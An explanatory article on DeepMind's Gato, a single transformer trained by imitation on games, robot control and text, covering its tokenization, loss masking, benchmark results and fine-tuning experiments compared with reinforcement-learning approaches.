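# DeepMind's Gato as evidence that general agents can be trained by imitation without reinforcement

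## What was the dispute over imitation and reward before Gato?

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made public in May 2022. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, reported that one network with one fixed set of weights could play Atari video games, caption photographs, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained its 1.2 billion weights only to predict text and the actions other agents had taken in recorded episodes. Gato itself never tried something, received a score and adjusted during training. For about two years, researchers had disagreed over whether broad competence would come from learning to maximize a score or from predicting data. Gato seemed to support prediction, though how strongly depends on what each side had claimed.

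### The vocabulary, in one small game

Key-to-Door is a grid game with three rooms. The player starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room and finishes in a room with a door. The player scores 1 point for reaching the door if they picked up the key, and nothing otherwise.

A policy is a rule that chooses the player's next move from what the player has observed. Every policy discussed below is a neural network. The reward is the number the game gives the player at each step, and the return is the total reward over one episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. In Key-to-Door, the return is either 1 or 0.

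Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. The network plays badly at first. When an episode happens to end in a point, the algorithm makes the moves in that episode a little more likely, and over many episodes the average return rises. This game is awkward because the point arrives long after the move that earned it, so the algorithm has to distinguish useful moves, like picking up the key, from irrelevant ones, like wandering around the middle room.

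Behaviour cloning does not use rewards. The network learns from recordings of an expert (the agent, program or person to imitate) to predict the expert's next move, using ordinary supervised training. It copies whatever play it is shown, whether skilled or aimless. Filtered behaviour cloning first discards episodes whose return falls below a threshold. Offline RL also learns from recordings, without fresh play, but its training objective uses the recorded rewards, so it can in principle favour the better moves in a mediocre log. In self-supervised pretraining, which comes before any particular task, the network learns to predict parts of its own data, such as the next word of a text.

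In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested several of these methods on Key-to-Door, using only recordings of players who moved at random. With 1,000 recorded episodes, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 1.4% of attempts, no better than the 3.1% for random play. Cloning only the successful episodes raised the rate to 69.9%. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong offline RL algorithm, reached 13.1%, because it could not trace the reward at the door back across the empty room to the key. With ten times as much data, filtered cloning rose to 95.1%, while the other two barely changed.

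Both cloning runs used the same kind of supervised training. The whole gap between 1.4% and 69.9% comes from using reward to choose the data, so a system described as having learned without reward may still have depended on it.

### Tools and agents

People who worked on AI safety had another reason to care how a system learned. They distinguished tool AI, which answers when asked, from agent AI, which chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A route planner that prints directions is a tool, and a car that drives itself to the airport is an agent. They worried mostly about agents, because a system that chooses actions for their effects may choose some that nobody wanted.

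Reinforcement learning seemed to lead straight to agents because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the return. A network trained only to predict the next word seemed to be a tool rather than an agent, since it had not been trained to achieve any outcome.

The training method never fully determined the type of system, though. A network that predicts an expert's next move can play the game itself once someone connects its predictions to the controls. In Key-to-Door, a policy trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement may take the same path to the key, and an observer could not tell them apart. They would probably behave differently if the key were somewhere the expert never had to look. The reinforced policy could then improve through further trial and error, while the imitating policy would have only the expert's habits to rely on.

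### The case for reward

Four DeepMind researchers made the boldest case for the reward view in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, it needs perception to find good nuts, motor control to gather them, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to find them again, and enough social sense to bluff about where they are. The researchers argued that nobody has to specify these abilities one by one, because pursuing the single goal in a rich enough environment requires them.

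Silver and colleagues also conjectured that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. Their best evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the final move. That signal was enough for it to discover new openings and learn to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues did not guarantee how much experience such learning would need in a richer world than Go.

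They also thought the alternatives would fall short. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human data does provide one, which is to do what the human did, so it may never get past behaviour that humans already show. In their view, offline data has the same limit, because it is enough only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large archive of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

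This leaves more room for a system like Gato than the title suggests. The argument is consistent with an imitator that does many things about as well as its experts, though one that regularly found solutions absent from its data would be a problem for it. The hypothesis itself is harder to test. Silver and colleagues allowed that a good reward-maximising agent might depend on undiscovered algorithms, so the failure of any existing agent is weak evidence against them. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim was so vague as to be almost meaningless. He seems to be right about the hypothesis, but the engineering conjecture has more content. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) objected on safety grounds in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, arguing that a single number is not enough for a generally intelligent system that also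 stays in line with human aims.

DeepMind's XLand project came closest to testing the conjecture. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world that generates its own games. Each goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, and the player earns 1 point for every time step in which the goal is met, up to 900. After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned at least one point in 95% of the held-out test tasks, including every one that humans could solve. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well without having practised either.

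"Scored" is a low bar, since one point out of a possible 900 is enough. Every task also shared the same controls and physics, and had a goal that a computer could check. It is more telling that plain RL on a fixed set of tasks did not work. Stooke and colleagues needed a filter that kept discarding tasks too easy or too hard for the agent's current level, and an exploration scheme that rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then for undoing it. With both in place, agents learning from scratch scored in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, but without them, agents learned nothing useful. Each new generation of agents also began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique known as distillation, before improving through RL.

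### The case for prediction

The one strong precedent for the rival expectation was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every input. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text. A user could then describe a new task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and GPT-3 would attempt it with no change to its weights. It sometimes performed nearly as well as systems trained specifically for the task, though it struggled on several datasets.

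People who saw GPT-3 as a model for the whole field concluded that a larger network, trained to predict more varied data, would acquire skills nobody had trained it for separately. Silver and colleagues called the progress significant but doubted that it would be sufficient, because people use language to get things done in a situation, and no fixed body of text covers every situation. GPT-3 could not settle the dispute because it produced only text. In 2020, nobody knew whether the same method could produce a system that controlled a robot or played a video game.

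### Why one network for many games was hard

There was a specific reason for doubt. RL had produced excellent players of single Atari games, each with its own network. A single network for all of them did much worse, and Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, traced a good part of the trouble to the scale of the returns. In the family of algorithms they used, each update to the policy's weights $\eta$ follows

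$$\Delta\eta \propto (G - v)\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_\eta(A \mid S)$$

where $\pi_\eta(A \mid S)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $A$ in state $S$, $G$ is the return that followed, and $v$ is the return the network had expected. The size of the change therefore grows with the size of the score. In Crazy Climber the running average of returns passed 2,500, while in Bowling it never went above 15. A network that learns both at once mostly learns Crazy Climber.

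The usual remedy was to clip every reward to a small range. This changes the task, because an agent with clipped rewards learns to score often rather than to score highly, and it doesn't help with games where rewards are rare. PopArt, the method of Hessel and colleagues, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns $G$ in each game and trains on $(G-\mu)/\sigma$ instead. Whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, it also rescales the network's last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same.

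On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, DeepMind's existing multi-game system, IMPALA, had a median score of 59.7 across 57 Atari games with clipped rewards. Adding PopArt raised the score to 110.7. When the researchers removed the clipping, IMPALA's median fell to 0.3, while the PopArt version scored 107.0. A control network with separate value predictions for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so extra capacity did not explain the improvement.

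Hessel and colleagues observed that multi-task training was already more common in supervised learning, where the usual losses are naturally on a comparable scale. Behaviour cloning largely avoids the problem of games having different score scales. Its data from both Crazy Climber and Bowling consist of screens and joystick moves, and its loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the expert's move. Tasks may still compete for the network's capacity, but a game can't dominate training just because its scores are larger.

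### Control as sequence prediction

In June 2021 two groups at Berkeley, one with partners at Facebook and Google, showed how to use a transformer in place of an RL algorithm. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, reads a sequence of items (tokens) and predicts what comes next.

Chen and colleagues rewrote each recorded episode as a sequence of tokens, three for each time step: the return-to-go, the state of the game and the player's action. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, $g_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the final step. In Key-to-Door, it is 1 at every step leading to a successful finish and 0 at every step of a failed episode. Their Decision Transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it. At playing time, the user enters the desired return,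 here 1, and the network produces the moves that tended to precede that result. After each move, the program subtracts any reward received from the desired return, and the network predicts the next action.

This amounts to behaviour cloning with one extra column in the data. Trained on the 1,000 random episodes of Key-to-Door, it succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to filtered cloning and far above CQL's 13.1%. Its Atari results were less consistent. Using 1% of an earlier RL agent's recorded play, Decision Transformer averaged 267.5 in Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, against 138.9 for plain cloning, though its results varied widely over three training runs. In Qbert it scored 15.4, about the same as cloning, while CQL scored 104.2. Across a set of simulated control tasks with plentiful data, cloning the best tenth of the recordings did as well as conditioning on return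 (56.7 against 56.1 on average), although finding that a tenth is the right share requires testing several cut-offs in the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method's central limitation as difficulty with stitching, which means joining good stretches of different episodes into one better episode.

The Trajectory Transformer, introduced by Janner, Li and Levine in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), predicts states and rewards as well as actions, without being given a target return. To choose a move, it generates many possible continuations of the episode, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, plays the first action of the best one and then repeats the search. If the search keeps the most probable continuations instead, the network imitates its data, and if it also looks no further than the next action,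 the procedure is exactly behaviour cloning. The same weights can therefore imitate or plan for reward, depending on how the search is run. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers both transformers as offline RL methods, which seems fair, since both use recorded rewards.

Neither group tried to train one model on hundreds of different tasks at once. Reed and colleagues did, using an even simpler method. Gato reads observations and actions as one long sequence and does not take a desired return as input. They said they used purely supervised training for simplicity, and that in principle RL could have trained the same network.

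## How does Gato turn games, robot control and text into one prediction task?

Text already comes as a sequence that a transformer can process, but camera images, joint angles and button presses do not. Much of Gato's design therefore consists of rules for converting every kind of data into tokens and putting those tokens in a fixed order. DeepMind could then train Gato on a recorded game in the same way as on a page of text.

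### Writing everything as tokens

Gato uses a standard program, SentencePiece, to split text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, and each piece becomes an integer from 0 to 31,999. Discrete values, such as the number of an Atari button, are already integers and stay between 0 and 1,023. The two ranges overlap, so the integer 5 can stand for a button or a word piece, and the network presumably has to use the surrounding tokens to distinguish them.

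Continuous values take more work, because one sensor may report thousandths and another hundreds. Reed and colleagues first compressed each sensor reading $x$ with the mu-law formula, which comes from audio coding:

$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(\mu|x|+1)}{\ln(\mu M+1)},\qquad \mu=100,\quad M=256$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ is the sign of $x$. Readings between −256 and 256 give results between −1 and 1, and the program clips results outside this range. It then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0, and adds 32,000 to the bin number so that these tokens don't overlap with text tokens.

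For a sensor reading of 10, for example, the numerator is $\ln 1{,}001 \approx 6.91$ and the denominator is $\ln 25{,}601 \approx 10.15$, so $F(10)\approx 0.68$. That point lies about 84% of the way from −1 to 1, in bin 860, and the token is 32860. Every reading from about 9.90 to 10.10 gets the same token, so Gato cannot distinguish them. The logarithm makes the bins much narrower for small readings than for large ones. The interval from 0 to 1 covers about 233 bins, while the interval from 100 to 101 covers only about half a bin. Gato bins continuous actions without using the formula, because all of its environments define them between −1 and 1.

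Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them from left to right and top to bottom. It rescales the pixel values and feeds them to the network without converting each patch into an integer.

Using one token per number is simple, but it makes sequences long. *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the length grows both with the number of values in an action and with how far ahead the policy predicts. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) found that this tokenization can also make learning harder when values are sampled finely. They trained a small transformer to predict a smooth curve through four given points, with each value in one of 256 bins, and varied the sampling of the curve from 25 to 800 points. The predictions were good with few samples, but the error rose steeply as the sampling became finer,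 until the model repeated the first value. Neighbouring values in a finely sampled curve are almost equal, so copying the last token already gives a low loss, and each new token adds very little to learn from.

Pertsch and colleagues address this problem by compressing a whole stretch of actions before tokenising it, using the same transform that JPEG applies to pictures. Their finding applies mainly to policies that output long runs of actions at a high rate. Gato chose one action at a time, and its real robot made 20 moves a second, so the toy experiment is weak evidence that Gato itself had this problem, but it is a good reason to doubt that Gato's rule would have worked unchanged on faster and more dexterous robots.

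### The order of the list

Each time step begins with the observation tokens, continues with a separator and ends with the action tokens. If an observation has several named parts, such as a camera image and a set of joint angles, the program puts them in alphabetical order by name, so that each part always turns up in the same place. An episode is its time steps in order. With $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches, $n$ sensor values and $A$ action values per step, an episode of $T$ steps has length

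$$L = T\,(k+m+n+1+A)$$

where the 1 is the separator. No term in this sum stands for a reward or, as in Decision Transformer, a desired return.

Gato can read 1,024 tokens at once. Reed and colleagues give the example of an image 80 pixels wide and 64 high, which is split into 5 × 4 = 20 patches. Suppose a game shows an image of this size at every step and takes one button press. Each step then needs 22 tokens, with 20 for the image, one for a separator and one for the action. The window fits 46 complete steps, or a little over two seconds of play at 20 steps a second. In a game like Key-to-Door, if Gato had picked up the key 50 steps earlier, the window would contain no record of that unless the screen still showed that it had the key. Fewer steps fit when images are larger, since a single observation can take more than a hundred tokens.

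A later open model shows that Gato could have done this differently. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) followed Gato's plan with JAT, a network about one-sixth the size. JAT condenses each observation into a single vector, however large the image, and uses a second vector for the action. They calculate that this makes the window, counted in time steps, 19 times longer than Gato's in Atari and more than 25 times longer in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks.

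### The network

Gato's transformer works on vectors of 2,048 numbers, so every token has to be converted into one. A learned lookup table supplies the vector for each integer token, and a small convolutional network (a single ResNet block) computes the vector for each image patch from its pixels.

Gato also adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place within its time step, with all action tokens sharing the same vector. Image patches get a further vector for their place in the image. In the 80-by-64 image, the patch in the second row and third column spans 25% to 50% of the height and 40% to 60% of the width. On a scale of 128 steps, this is 32 to 64 down and 51 to 77 across. During training, Gato picks a random position within each range and looks up its vector. After training, it always uses the middle of the range. Because positions are relative to the image's size, the same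 table of vectors works for images of different resolutions.

The vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, 16 attention heads let every position draw information from the positions before it, and a feedforward network with 8,192 hidden units processes the result. Gato then assigns a probability to each possible next token. It uses the same weights to predict a chat reply or a joint torque, with no separate output layer for each game or robot.

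### The loss and its mask

For one training sequence of 1,024 tokens, $z_1$ to $z_{1024}$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{1024} m_i\,\bigl(-\ln q_i\bigr),\qquad q_i=p_\theta(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the network, with weights $\theta$, gave to token $z_i$ after reading the ones before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. The loss for a batch is the sum over its sequences. If Gato gave the expert's button press a probability of 0.5, the press adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. If it gave only 0.01, the press adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down. On text this is ordinary language-model training, and on recorded episodes it is behaviour cloning.

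The mask is zero for image patches and sensor readings. Gato takes these as input, and training on words and actions still changes how it processes them, but the loss doesn't measure how well it predicts them. It therefore never learns to predict the next screen or a joint sensor's reading after a movement. Leaving out images almost follows from the token rules, since a patch has no integer that the network could assign a probability. Sensor readings do have integers, so Gato could have predicted them without any change to the network.

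Unlike the Trajectory Transformer, Gato therefore has no trained forecast to search through, and it picks each action directly from the preceding tokens. The mask also reduces the number of tokens that count toward the loss. In the illustrative game, only 46 tokens in a full window count, one for each step, whereas every token counts in a window of text.

Reed and colleagues did not test whether predicting observations would have helped. Gallouédec and colleagues did, on six tasks that included Atari's Pong and a simulated walking robot. Their loss was

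$$\mathcal{L}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$ measures errors about observations, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ measures errors about actions, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. With actions only, JAT reached 94.5% of the expert score. At $\kappa = 0.005$ it reached 99.1%, and at $\kappa = 0.5$ the extra task seemed to hold it back. So a light dose of observation prediction helped a small model on tasks it could nearly do already. Six easy tasks leave little room for improvement, however, and the experiment does not show how much Gato lost on its harder ones.

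Robotics researchers have since gone much further in this direction. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several ways to add the prediction of future images to a robot policy. One is an extra prediction task during training, much as in JAT. Another is a single model that generates video and actions together, which has the difficulties of both. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the second method in DreamZero, an NVIDIA model whose developers include Scott Reed, the first author of the Gato paper. DreamZero predicts the next stretch of video along with the actions that would produce it. On new tasks and in new surroundings, its average progress was more than twice that of leading robot policies built on image-and-text models. DreamZero also started from a network already trained on web-scale video, so the comparison does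 not isolate the effect of predicting observations, but it does suggest that Gato's mask left out something useful.

### The size of the training run

DeepMind trained Gato for 1 million steps, each on a batch of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Multiplying these gives

$$10^6 \times 512 \times 1{,}024 \approx 524 \text{ billion tokens}$$

This is the number of tokens Gato read, counting repeats. Because of the mask, Gato had to predict far fewer. Training took about four days on a 16-by-16 block of Google's TPU v3 chips.

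Most episodes and documents are longer than 1,024 tokens, so Gato was trained on random stretches of that length, which often began partway through a game. Each batch mixed the domains in roughly equal shares, with some extra weight, set by hand, for larger and better datasets. The network received no label for a sequence's domain. For the games and robots, the sequences were recordings of other agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning.

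### Prompting with a demonstration

An Atari screen shows which game is being played, but a simulated robot arm may look the same, with the same sensors and controls, whether its task is to open a drawer or to close it. Many multi-task systems identify the task by giving each one a number as an extra input. Reed and colleagues instead showed Gato an example of the task, a method they borrowed from language models.

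DeepMind began 25% of the training sequences with a prompt, a piece of another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which showed the finished result, such as an open drawer, and so could serve as a goal. The other half came from random points. In tests on control tasks, the default prompt was the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. DeepMind also expected prompting to reduce self-delusion, in which an imitator treats its own earlier actions as evidence about the situation, as if an expert had chosen them.

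A prompt resembles the worked examples that a user could give GPT-3, but it helped Gato much less. Reed and colleagues tried prompts of different structures and got very similar performance. In environments that Gato had not trained on, a prompt did not significantly improve performance in early tests. They attributed this to Gato's short context window, which holds only a few moments of a demonstration for image-heavy tasks. The method diagram in DeepMind's (2022) announcement of Gato marked the prompt as optional.

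Results from JAT suggest another explanation, that the first observation is often enough to identify the task. Gallouédec and colleagues trained one model on ten Meta-World tasks without a demonstration or any other label to identify the task, and it still reached 97.6% of the expert score, averaged over the middle half of its results. Separate models for each task did only slightly better. The standard version of JAT also receives the latest reward as part of each observation, to help it recognise the task. The version with rewards did better than the one without 51.8% of the time, give or take 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Ten tasks are a small sample, and Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that on the full set of 50, confusion between tasks may explain some of JAT's failures.

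### From predictions to actions

After training, the weights stay fixed and Gato acts in a loop. The program turns the prompt into tokens, adds the first observation and a separator, and feeds the sequence to Gato, which samples the next token from its predicted probabilities. If the action has several parts, such as the torques for several joints, the program adds each sampled token to the sequence before Gato generates the next, so each part can depend on the earlier ones.

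The environment's specification fixes how many tokens make up an action. When Gato has produced that many, the program applies the tokenization rules in reverse to turn them into a button press or a set of torques, which it sends to the game or the robot. Reed and colleagues describe the environment then advancing one step and returning a new observation, after which the cycle repeats. In a conversation, the tokens are words, and the other person's reply takes the place of the observation.

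During play, Gato also kept some of its internal results from earlier in the sequence, a technique from the Transformer-XL model. This can preserve some information that no longer fits in the context window. Reed and colleagues found that it helped, although they had not used it in training.

### Why the real robot set the limit on size

Unlike a simulator, a real robot arm and the blocks around it don't pause while the network computes. DeepMind's block-stacking robot needed a new command 20 times a second, which left 0.05 seconds for each decision. The standard loop was too slow, so Reed and colleagues made two changes for the robot.

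To speed Gato up, DeepMind cut its context from 1,024 tokens to a single time step and had it produce all the tokens of an action in one pass through the network. This required training it with the action tokens in its input set to zero, so that it learned to predict each one without reading the others. Even so, the 1.2-billion-parameter model, running on a consumer graphics card, exceeded its time limit by about 0.01 seconds per step.

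The robot version of Gato was therefore much simpler than the version that played games. Its context held only one time step, so it had no room for a demonstration and no memory of what it had just done. It mapped the current camera images and joint readings to a movement, as an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy does, though its training had also included games and text.

This deadline is also why Gato is small. GPT-3, two years older, had about 150 times as many parameters. Reed and colleagues wrote that they chose the largest scale that still allowed real-time control of a robot, then around 1.2 billion parameters, and that they expected better hardware to raise that limit. By 2026, DreamZero could control a robot in real time with 14 billion parameters, after Ye and colleagues optimised it to run 38 times faster. It does this by producing a short run of actions about seven times a second,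 so each step covers more time than Gato's.

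## How well did Gato perform, on its training tasks and on new ones?

Reed and colleagues judged Gato mainly against the agents it had copied. They ran it for 50 episodes on each simulated control task, averaged the returns, and placed the average on a scale where 0% is a player that acts at random and 100% is the task's expert:

$$\text{expert score}=100\times\frac{G_{\text{Gato}}-G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{expert}}-G_{\text{random}}}$$

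Each $G$ is the average return of the player named in its subscript. If random play earns 200 points, the expert earns 1,200 and Gato averages 700, Gato's expert score is 50%. A score of 100% does not mean human level, because almost all the experts were neural networks, and in one grid game the expert was a hand-written program. Some early readers mistakenly credited Gato with matching people on more than a hundred tasks.

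### The tasks it trained on

DeepMind reports that Gato scored above 50% of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Eight of the 604 are collections of text or of images with text, which have no expert score to compare with. Gato therefore passed the threshold on about three-quarters of the 596 control tasks.

Those 596 tasks are less varied than they might seem, because two-thirds of them come from three families. DeepMind Lab, a simulated 3D world seen in first person, accounts for 254. Another 110 belong to the DeepMind Control Suite, whose 30 or so exercises with simulated bodies appear in up to four versions, which use sensor readings, camera images, slightly altered bodies or heavily altered bodies. The other 38 use three simulated walking and hopping robots with different sets of limbs. A network that does well in one family can therefore pass the mark on dozens or hundreds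 of tasks.

The score also depends on how good the expert was. In DeepMind Lab, the expert was a single RL agent trained on 18 tasks, and DeepMind recorded its play on all the Lab tasks without training it further. Where that agent played badly, its score (counted as 100%) was easy to match. The results for other domains are more informative than the total.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's result |
|---|---|---|
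| Atari games | 51 | at or above the average human score in 23, more than twice that score in 11 |
| BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | above 80% in all but three |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | above 50% in 44, above 80% in 35, above 90% in 3 |
| Control Suite, from sensor readings | 30 | above 50% in 21, above 80% in 18 |

Gato learned almost every Meta-World task fairly well, but it came within 10% of the expert on only three. In the Control Suite, it tended to do either well or badly, scoring above 80% in 18 exercises, below 50% in nine, and in between in only three. In Atari, the RL agents that had supplied the recordings outscored it overall.

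BossLevel, the hardest level in BabyAI, combines the skills of all the others. Gato scored 75% on it, while two earlier systems, each trained on that level alone with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%. DeepMind had collected only 100,000 demonstrations for each level, so Gato nearly matched the weaker system with a tenth as many examples, while also learning several hundred other tasks. Oddly, Gato did worse on two easier levels that involve unlocking a door, scoring slightly below 75% on one and 59% on the other.

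### What the same design did with one domain

DeepMind also trained two specialist models with Gato's design, each on a single domain. These runs give the best measure of how much performance Gato lost by training on many domains.

The Atari specialist had the same 1.18 billion weights as Gato and also learned by copying recorded play, from the same 51 games. It beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato did so in 23. In the seven games where the specialist fell short, the recorded experts were themselves below human level. Adding everything else to the training mix reduced the number of games in which the network beat the average human by nearly half.

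Gato may have trailed the Atari specialist because it lacked the capacity to learn 51 games well alongside its other tasks, or because it trained on them too little, since they supplied only about a tenth of its training sequences. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That would follow if capacity was the problem, but they ran no experiment to separate the two explanations, and longer training might have helped just as much.

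The Meta-World specialist had 79 million weights, about one-fifteenth as many as Gato. DeepMind trained it on all 50 Meta-World tasks and ran it 500 times on each. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average, which Reed and colleagues believed to be the first near-perfect result by a single network on the whole set. It did this without the extra information from the physics simulator that Gato received. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the specialist's is a success rate and Gato's is a percentage of an expert's score. Still, Gato scored above 90% on only three tasks, which gives little reason to think that its wider training helped it with robot arms.

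### Stacking blocks with a real arm

The real robot had to stack a red object on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The objects are awkward shapes, some with slanted faces, so the arm often has to turn one or choose its grip carefully. DeepMind kept five sets of shapes out of the training data and gave Gato 200 attempts with each set.

Gato succeeded in 50.2% of attempts on average, from 24.5% with the hardest set of shapes to 76.5% with the easiest. An earlier DeepMind policy, BC-IMP, trained only on stacking with filtered behaviour cloning, averaged 49%. Gato made a thousand attempts, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. In a second test, where the training data did include the test shapes, an earlier version of Gato averaged 75.6% and BC-IMP 74.6%.

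Gato and the dedicated robot policy therefore performed about equally, which is a respectable result for a network that also played Atari and captioned photographs. Training on so many kinds of task does not seem to have hurt Gato's performance here, but it did not visibly help either. If the games, text and simulated robots had taught Gato something useful about handling objects, the benefit should have appeared on this task, which used shapes the arm had never handled.

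### Conversation and captions

Gato was at its weakest with language. Reed and colleagues published samples of its captions and conversations but no benchmark scores for either. They picked the conversations by hand, yet in one of them Gato names Marseille as the capital of France. They described its replies as usually relevant but often superficial or wrong. In its captions, Gato tends to identify the main object in a photograph but get the details wrong.

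This result is weak evidence about Gato's design, because the model trained on so little text. Plain text made up about 7% of its training sequences, or some 35 billion tokens, while the much larger GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion. A text-only model of Gato's size would probably have conversed better, but DeepMind did not publish that comparison.

### Larger and smaller versions

To test the effect of size, Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights on the same data. They averaged the expert scores within each domain and then across domains, so that DeepMind Lab's 254 tasks wouldn't dominate the result. After training on the same number of tokens, each larger model did clearly better than the next smaller one.

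The larger models did better, as work on language models had led people to expect, though three sizes are limited evidence of a trend. They may have done better because they learned more of what the tasks have in common, or simply because they had room to store more separate skills. The average expert score would rise in either case, and only a test on unfamiliar tasks could show which explanation is right.

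### Four tasks it had never seen

DeepMind left four tasks out of training: using a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it, assembling two parts with a simulated arm in Meta-World, collecting apples in DeepMind Lab, and playing Boxing on Atari.

Prompting Gato with a demonstration had not helped with unfamiliar tasks, so Reed and colleagues tried fine-tuning. They trained a pretrained network further on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task, then measured how well it performed. To find out which part of the earlier training was useful, they compared four starting points: a network pretrained on all of Gato's data, one pretrained only on data from the new task's domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining. Each comparison required training new networks from scratch, so they used the 364-million-weight version to save computing time.

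On the cart-and-pole task, pretraining on all the data worked best, and pretraining on the Control Suite alone came second. Pretraining on text and images was no better than training from scratch. On the assembly task, the full dataset again came first and the Control Suite second. The full dataset's lead was smaller but held at every number of demonstrations, and pretraining on text and images was worse than training from scratch.

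These two results are the best evidence in Gato's favour, because training on the full dataset beat training on data from the task's own domain. The advantage probably came from data on other simulated robots, since both tasks use sensor readings and no images, and pretraining on text and images alone didn't help with one task and hurt performance on the other. A network trained on data from dozens of simulated bodies balancing may well learn to balance a pole faster, and the Atari data may not have contributed.

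In the apple-foraging task, pretraining on DeepMind Lab data alone brought the score close to the maximum of 19, which left little room for the other data to improve it. Pretraining on text and images also worked better than no pretraining. Reed and colleagues suggested that DeepMind Lab's scenes look natural enough for skills learned from photographs to carry over.

In Boxing, by contrast, the network with no pretraining, which started from random weights, learned better than all three pretrained ones, including the one that had trained on the other Atari games. Reed and colleagues guessed that this was because the game's screen looks too different from everything else in the data.

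Four tasks, only one of them an Atari game (Boxing), are weak evidence for any general claim. The scoring also adds some uncertainty. DeepMind tested each network on 10 episodes every 100 training steps, averaged five neighbouring tests, and reported the highest average reached at any point in training. Because the results are noisy, choosing the highest average somewhat overstates how good each policy was. This should affect the comparison between the four starting points much less, since all were scored the same way.

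None of the four tasks is very different from the training data either. Gato had trained on 45 other tasks with the Meta-World arm and 254 others in DeepMind Lab. Reed and colleagues described the experiment as a test of whether the agent could solve "a completely new task efficiently", but a new task in a familiar environment is a fairly easy version of that test.

### Adapting the robot

Gato's most striking result on a new task came from stacking objects with a robot arm. All of its stacking data showed the arm putting a red object on a blue one, and DeepMind wanted it to put blue on green. A person guided the real arm through 500 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, producing 2 hours and 45 minutes of recordings. DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on these, mixed with a small share of simulated examples, and it then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data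 succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes lifted it onto the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

Pretraining clearly accounts for the difference between 0.5% and 60%. The comparison does not show whether the pretraining had to be broad, because Gato had already seen hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes, nearly all simulated. A network pretrained only on those episodes might have adapted just as well.

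Reed and colleagues tested something close to this in simulation, using the held-out shapes. They repeated the comparison of starting points and added a network pretrained only on the Control Suite. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. After fine-tuning on a single episode, it matched an offline RL agent trained on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, and with more episodes it outperformed that agent. Even the network pretrained only on the Control Suite beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on many demonstrations. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that Gato might not be using what it learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

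More varied data helped on the cart and pole task but hurt performance on stacking. This may be because stacking already had plenty of data of its own, though the experiments don't establish that.

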